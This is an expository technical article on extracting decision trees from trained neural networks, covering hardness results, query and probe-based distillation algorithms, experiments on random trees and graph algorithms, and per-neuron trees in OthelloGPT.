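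Learning theorists have studied whether an efficient algorithm can always find the small tree. It almost certainly cannot if it can only query the network. It can do much better if it also reads the network's hidden units and those units encode the tree's intermediate steps in a convenient form.

### Why queries are not enough

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) prove in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that, even when some tree of size $s$ computes a target function exactly, it is NP-hard to find a tree of size $s$ that agrees with the target on all but a small constant share of inputs. The proof allows any distribution of inputs. The result holds even if the algorithm gets a full description of the target in the form of a larger decision tree. Having a network's weights therefore doesn't remove the difficulty unless the weights have some helpful structure.

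The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover, which is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. For a graph with $n$ vertices, it uses a function of $n$ bits, one per vertex, that equals 1 when exactly two bits are on and an edge joins their vertices, and 0 otherwise. Any tree for this function has a path on which every test finds a 0. The vertices tested on this path form a vertex cover, because if the path missed both ends of some edge, the input with only those two bits on would reach the same leaf as the all-zero input, although the two inputs have different classes.

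If the graph has $m$ edges and its smallest vertex cover has $k$ vertices, every tree for this function has at least $k + m$ tests, and some tree has at most $k + m + mn$. The $mn$ gap between these bounds is too large to estimate $k$ from the size of the smallest tree, so Koch and colleagues pad the function to multiply $k + m$ without changing $mn$. They also construct a distribution on which any tree that is too small misclassifies a constant fraction of inputs, which extends the result to approximate trees.

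Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) prove in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree may be larger than necessary by any constant factor. They take the parity of the outputs of several independent copies of the function, which multiplies the tree sizes together. If two possible sizes for the original function differ by 10%, using eight copies makes them differ by more than a factor of two.

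The known algorithms are either too slow or can return a tree too large to read. Dynamic programming finds a tree of the right size but takes time $2^{O(n)}$. A 1989 algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler takes only $n^{O(\log s)}$, but its tree can also be as large as $n^{O(\log s)}$. With 100 bits and a target of 32 leaves, this size bound is about 10 billion if the hidden constant is 1.

All of these hardness results are worst-case. They rule out an efficient algorithm that works for every function with a small tree, but the functions that trained networks compute may be easier. The hard trees are also unusually deep, because one path has to test a whole vertex cover.

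### Uniformly random inputs

The problem is much easier when every input is equally likely. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan, 2021) gives a query algorithm for this case that runs in time $\text{poly}(n) \cdot s^{O(\log\log s)}$. The exponent grows very slowly, since $\log_2 \log_2 s$ is 2.3 for 32 leaves and 4.3 for a million. The algorithm is also agnostic, so if no small tree matches the target exactly, it finds one that is nearly as accurate as the best small tree.

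This formula leaves out the permitted error $\varepsilon$. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), which still relies on the 2021 algorithm, gives the time in full as

$$\text{poly}(n) \cdot (s/\varepsilon)^{O(\log((\log s)/\varepsilon))}$$

For 32 leaves and an error of 5%, the second factor is about $4 \times 10^{18}$ if the hidden constant is 1. A tree of depth five on 100 bits has only 2.5 billion possible paths from the root, so checking all of them would be quicker. The formula describes how the running time grows for large problems and is of little use for estimating it on small ones. Real data are also rarely uniform. The 2026 paper combines the algorithm with a test of whether the inputs are close enough to uniform for the guarantee to hold, which raises the running time to $(n/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$.

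*Open Problem* (2022), a note by the same group as the 2021 paper, poses the problem of finding an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $n$, $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$. It also explains that queries seem necessary because an algorithm that uses only averages over random examples, as CART does when it scores a split, needs at least $n^{\Omega(\log s)}$ of these averages in the worst case.

### Giving the algorithm the network itself

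In PAC-learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, an algorithm receives random inputs with their labels and must probably return an approximately correct model. Boix-Adserà defines PAC-distillation by keeping this goal and giving the algorithm the source model $f$ as well, including its weights. An algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ succeeds if, for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and every $f$ in the source class,

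$$\Pr_{S \sim \mathcal{D}^n}\big[\text{error}_{f,\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{A}(S, f)) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ unlabeled inputs. The algorithm can label them by running $f$, so distillation is never harder than learning.

Recovering a rule from a trained network can be far easier than learning it from data. Suppose a network uses only $k$ of its $d$ input bits. Learning such a function from noisy examples probably takes at least on the order of $d^k$ steps, or 10 billion for five bits out of 100. If we can choose inputs and see how the network classifies them, we can start with two inputs that it puts in different classes and change half of the differing bits in the first to match the second. The new input's class must differ from that of at least one of the original two, so we repeat with that pair. With 100 bits, at most seven rounds isolate a bit that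 the network uses. Boix-Adserà cites a known algorithm that finds all $k$ bits and the complete rule with on the order of $k \log d + 2^k \log(1/\delta)$ evaluations of the network.

Distillation also needs little data when the target class can copy the source to any desired accuracy. Boix-Adserà proves that $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ inputs are enough in this case, which is 60 inputs for an error of 5% and a failure probability of 5%. But the theorem allows unlimited computing time, which is the resource that the hardness results above show to be the obstacle.

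### What the network must have stored

To save time, Boix-Adserà relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode useful features of an input as weighted sums of their activations. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of all $m$ hidden activations for an input $x$. A literal is a bit or its negation, and every path from the root of a tree, whether or not it ends at a leaf, is an AND of literals. The assumption is that for every such path $S$, there is a list of weights $w_S$ with

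$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \text{AND}_S(x) \text{ for all } x, \qquad \lVert w_S \rVert \le \tau$$

The limit $\tau$ excludes ANDs that the network represents so faintly that only huge weights could recover them.

The three-test tree above has seven paths. A ReLU network can compute it with two hidden units, $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_3)$, by predicting "positive" when $h_1 + h_2 > 0.5$. If the list $\varphi(x)$ also includes the input bits and a constant 1, every AND has a short formula:

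| Path | AND | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Root only | always 1 | $1$ |
| $x_1 = 0$ | not $x_1$ | $1 - x_1$ |
| $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ | not $x_1$ and not $x_2$ | $1 - x_1 - h_1$ |
| $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ | not $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $h_1$ |
| $x_1 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$ | $x_1$ and not $x_3$ | $h_2$ |
| $x_1 = 1$, $x_3 = 1$ | $x_1$ and $x_3$ | $x_1 - h_2$ |

The largest weight vector here has length $\sqrt{3}$, so a $\tau$ of 1.8 is enough.

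Without the input bits, the assumption fails. Both hidden units are off when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0, and also when $x_1$ and $x_3$ are 1, so no formula based on them can recover $x_1$. A network can therefore compute a tree perfectly without storing the result of the tree's first test. A network with hundreds of units in its first layer is less likely to lose this information, but its accuracy doesn't guarantee that the information is kept.

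### Searching for the paths

The algorithm has two stages. It begins by collecting ANDs that might be paths in the tree:

1. Start with the empty AND, which is always 1.
2. For each AND in the current set, fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations with weights of length at most $\tau$. Discard the AND if the probe's mean squared error is too high.
3. Extend each remaining AND by one literal, in every possible way, and return to step 2 until the ANDs are as long as the tree is deep.

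In the example, extending the empty AND gives 200 single literals, which all pass because the input bits are in the list. Extending $x_1$ gives 198 candidates, one for each other bit and its negation. The candidate "$x_1$ and not $x_3$" equals $h_2$, so its probe has no error. The best probe for "$x_1$ and $x_{57}$" has a mean squared error of 1/16, because nothing in the network combines these two bits, so the algorithm discards this candidate. If the algorithm probes all 19,800 pairs of literals, only eight pass. Four are the paths to the leaves. The other four are by-products such as "$x_1$ and $x_2$", which passes because it equals $x_2 - h_1$ but isn't a path in the tree.

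These by-products do no harm, because the second stage chooses among the surviving ANDs. For each one, the algorithm estimates

$$v_S = \Pr[S \text{ holds and } f(x) = 1] - \Pr[S \text{ holds and } f(x) = 0]$$

A leaf at $S$ should predict 1 if $v_S$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. If every leaf does this, the absolute values of $v_S$ over the leaves add up to $2F - 1$, where $F$ is the tree's fidelity.

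Dynamic programming then finds the best subtree of each size below each AND, working from the longest ANDs to the shortest. Below "$x_1$", a test of $x_3$ gives leaves with values of 0.25 and −0.25, whose absolute values add up to 0.5. A test of $x_2$ gives two leaves with a value of 0, because each holds an even mix of classes. The algorithm chooses $x_3$ and, for the same reason, $x_2$ below "not $x_1$". The totals for the two subtrees add up to 1, which means 100% fidelity. Unlike a greedy algorithm, dynamic programming scores $x_1$ by the best subtrees that can follow it.

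### Why few wrong paths survive

The search is fast only if most ANDs fail the probe. There are 2.4 billion ANDs of five literals on 100 bits, and the algorithm cannot afford to keep many of them. Boix-Adserà proves a limit on how many can pass. When the probes have no error, a short argument gives a limit of the same kind:

1. Write each bit as +1 or −1. An AND of $k$ literals is then a product of $k$ factors of the form $(1 \pm x_i)/2$. Multiplying these out gives a term in which all $k$ bits are multiplied together, with a coefficient of $\pm 2^{-k}$.
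2. On uniform inputs, the products of different sets of bits are uncorrelated.
3. Let $c$ list the average of such a product times each activation. If a weighted sum of activations equals the AND, then $w \cdot c = \pm 2^{-k}$. Since $w$ has length at most $\tau$, $c$ has length at least $2^{-k}/\tau$.
4. Because the products are uncorrelated, the squared lengths of all the $c$ vectors add up to at most $B^2$, where $B$ is the greatest length of $\varphi(x)$.

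So at most $4^k \tau^2 B^2$ different sets of bits can pass. Each set allows $2^k$ choices of which bits to negate, so at most $8^k \tau^2 B^2$ ANDs can pass. If $\tau B$ is 10, the limit for ANDs of five literals is 3.3 million, about one in 700 of the total. The limit is looser for wide networks because $B$ usually grows with the number of units.

The lemma in the paper permits the probe a mean squared error of up to $2^{-k-2}$, which is too large for the lemma's bound to hold. Suppose $\varphi(x)$ contains only a constant 1 and 200 bits written as ±1. The formula $(1 \pm x_i \pm x_j)/4$ then approximates any AND of two literals with an error of exactly 1/16, which the lemma permits. All 79,600 such ANDs qualify, but the lemma's bound is 38,592. The proof actually uses a tolerance of $2^{-2k-4}$, and the result holds with that tolerance. The correction makes each probe require more resources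 but doesn't change the form of the main theorem.

That theorem applies to a network that computes a tree of size $s$ and depth $r$ and satisfies the assumption. For uniform inputs, the algorithm finds a tree of the same size with error at most $\varepsilon$, in time polynomial in $d$, $m$, $s$, $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(1/\delta)$, $\tau$ and $B$. For arbitrary inputs, the time is also polynomial in $2^r$.

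The extra factor comes from deep paths, which uniform inputs rarely follow. A very lopsided tree with 32 leaves can have a depth of 31. With uniform inputs, an algorithm that stops at depth 10 misses only what happens below a path that one input in 1,024 takes. Under another distribution, most inputs might take that path, so the algorithm has to follow it to the end, and the factor becomes $2^{31}$, or about 2 billion. For a balanced tree, $2^r$ is roughly the number of leaves, so the factor adds little. Boix-Adserà lists removing the factor as an open problem.

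### The experiment on random trees

Boix-Adserà tested the method on five random trees at each depth from 2 to 5, with 100-bit inputs. He trained a five-layer ResNet on each tree's labels, using 100,000 random examples for depths 2 to 4 and a million for depth 5. He doesn't name the activation function, though ResNets normally use ReLU. He replaced the limit on the weights with a fixed number of ANDs at each level, choosing those whose probes had the lowest error on held-out inputs.

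| Depth | ANDs kept per level | Inputs classified correctly, range over five trees | Average number of probes | Share of possible ANDs probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2,141 | 11% |
| 3 | 10 | 87–100% | 4,090 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74–88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69–81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
| 5 | 100 | 87–97% | 71,525 | 0.003% |
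| 5 | 1,000 | 97–100% | 539,362 | 0.02% |

With 1,000 ANDs kept, the method scored 100%, to the nearest percentage point, on four of the five deepest trees. On the fifth it scored 97%, which is what a tree would score if it missed one test on its bottom level. The algorithm probed only about one in 4,600 of the possible ANDs, so the networks' activations must have contained a lot of information about which paths to follow. This is good evidence that the assumption holds in these networks.

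The results are weaker evidence that the method is needed, because they include no greedy baseline. If a complete tree of depth 5 has random labels at its leaves, the root test changes the share of positives by about 14 percentage points on average, while a test on the bottom level changes it by at most 6. CART could therefore often find the right first test from a large sample labelled by the network, although it would sometimes choose another and grow a larger tree. Running CART on samples labelled by the same 20 networks would show how much the probes add.

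### From random trees to other networks

The experiment's conditions were favourable because each network learned from labels that a tree had produced, so a small tree was certain to exist. When a network computes something like parity, which no small tree can approximate on uniform inputs, the algorithm still returns the best tree it can build from the ANDs it has collected. Only a check on fresh inputs shows that the tree's fidelity is poor.

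The inputs were also uniformly random bits. The proof needs uniform inputs even when the real distribution is different, because the first stage runs its probes on them and only the second stage uses real inputs. A network trained on medical records may represent a path perfectly for real patients but not for random combinations of diagnoses, and the probe would then reject a correct path. The argument that few ANDs can pass also doesn't apply to continuous features, because tests such as "age above 50" and "age above 51" are almost perfectly correlated.

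Boix-Adserà cites many studies in which linear probes recovered features from trained networks, including the sentiment of a text and whether a statement is true. But these are mostly single features, and the algorithm needs the network to linearly represent every AND along every path. A network could represent "over 50" and "high cholesterol" linearly without doing the same for "over 50 and high cholesterol". Theory supports combinations in a special case, where certain networks that learn a function of a few bits by gradient descent become able to represent any other function of those bits with small weights. But that result is for a few bits, and a complete tree of depth 5 can test 31 different ones.

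*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026), a follow-up, found less support for the assumption. Le and Weber extend the method to algorithms that repeat a local rule at every vertex of a graph, such as one that checks whether a path connects two vertices. They prove that even checking for a path of at most two edges requires a tree of more than polynomial size, although the local rule may still be a small tree. Their method therefore recovers the local rule and runs it repeatedly, but it takes time exponential in the number of vertices.

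Le and Weber tested the method on graphs with six vertices and six rounds of updates, again with a five-layer ResNet as the teacher. With local trees of depth 2, the teacher was 100% accurate, but the recovered algorithm was right on only 74% to 76% of inputs. Probing every possible AND made no difference, so the search for candidates was not the cause of the errors. The recovered algorithm was around 90% accurate at depth 3 and below 70% at greater depths, where the teacher was only 79% to 88% accurate. Part of the lost accuracy may come from shortcuts in assembling the trees, since they discarded most of the collected ANDs and estimated the rest of the calculation by random sampling.

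The probes also performed poorly. At depth 2, their average squared error on test inputs was 0.21 with no limit on the weights and 1.94 with a strict limit. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.25 on any yes/no function, and a probe whose weights are all zero has an error of at most 1. The unrestricted probes were therefore only slightly better than a constant, and the restricted ones were worse than a probe with all-zero weights, which suggests a problem with how they were trained. At depth 3, the unrestricted error rose to 0.33, worse than the constant. Errors were lower at depths 4 and 5, but longer ANDs are rarely true, so a probe that always outputs 0 would also improve. Le and Weber describe low error under the limit as evidence for the assumption, but these figures provide very little support for it.

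Boix-Adserà doesn't expect trees to work for large language models, which memorise far more than a small tree can hold. He suggests distilling them into something else, such as a short program with access to a large memory, or distilling only the upper layers.

### Trees for single neurons

Another option is to fit a tree to one hidden neuron at a time. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) does this for neurons in the MLP layers of a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. These layers are the parts of a transformer that resemble an ordinary network. One kind of tree predicts a neuron's activation, and another predicts only whether the neuron is on or off.

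Instead of the raw sequence of moves, the trees test 320 yes/no features that a player would recognise: whether each of the 64 squares is empty, "mine" or "yours", which square the last move used, and which pieces it flipped. These features are computed from the game, but trees that used linear readings of the model's activations performed about as well. This is a simpler form of the linear representation hypothesis, because it requires the squares of the board to be readable from the activations, but not every AND of them.

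The paper describes a neuron from earlier work that fires when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is an AND of three literals, so a tree can represent it as a single path, and one ReLU unit can compute it by adding the three features and subtracting 2. When a single neuron computes an AND, fitting a tree to that neuron can recover the AND without a search through weighted sums of all the activations.

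A tree that predicts when a single neuron is on is easier to read than one for the whole network, but it explains much less, because a reader still has to work out how later layers use the neuron. If the neuron is rarely on, the reader also has to compare the tree's fidelity with that of a single leaf that always predicts "off", since that leaf is already right on most inputs.
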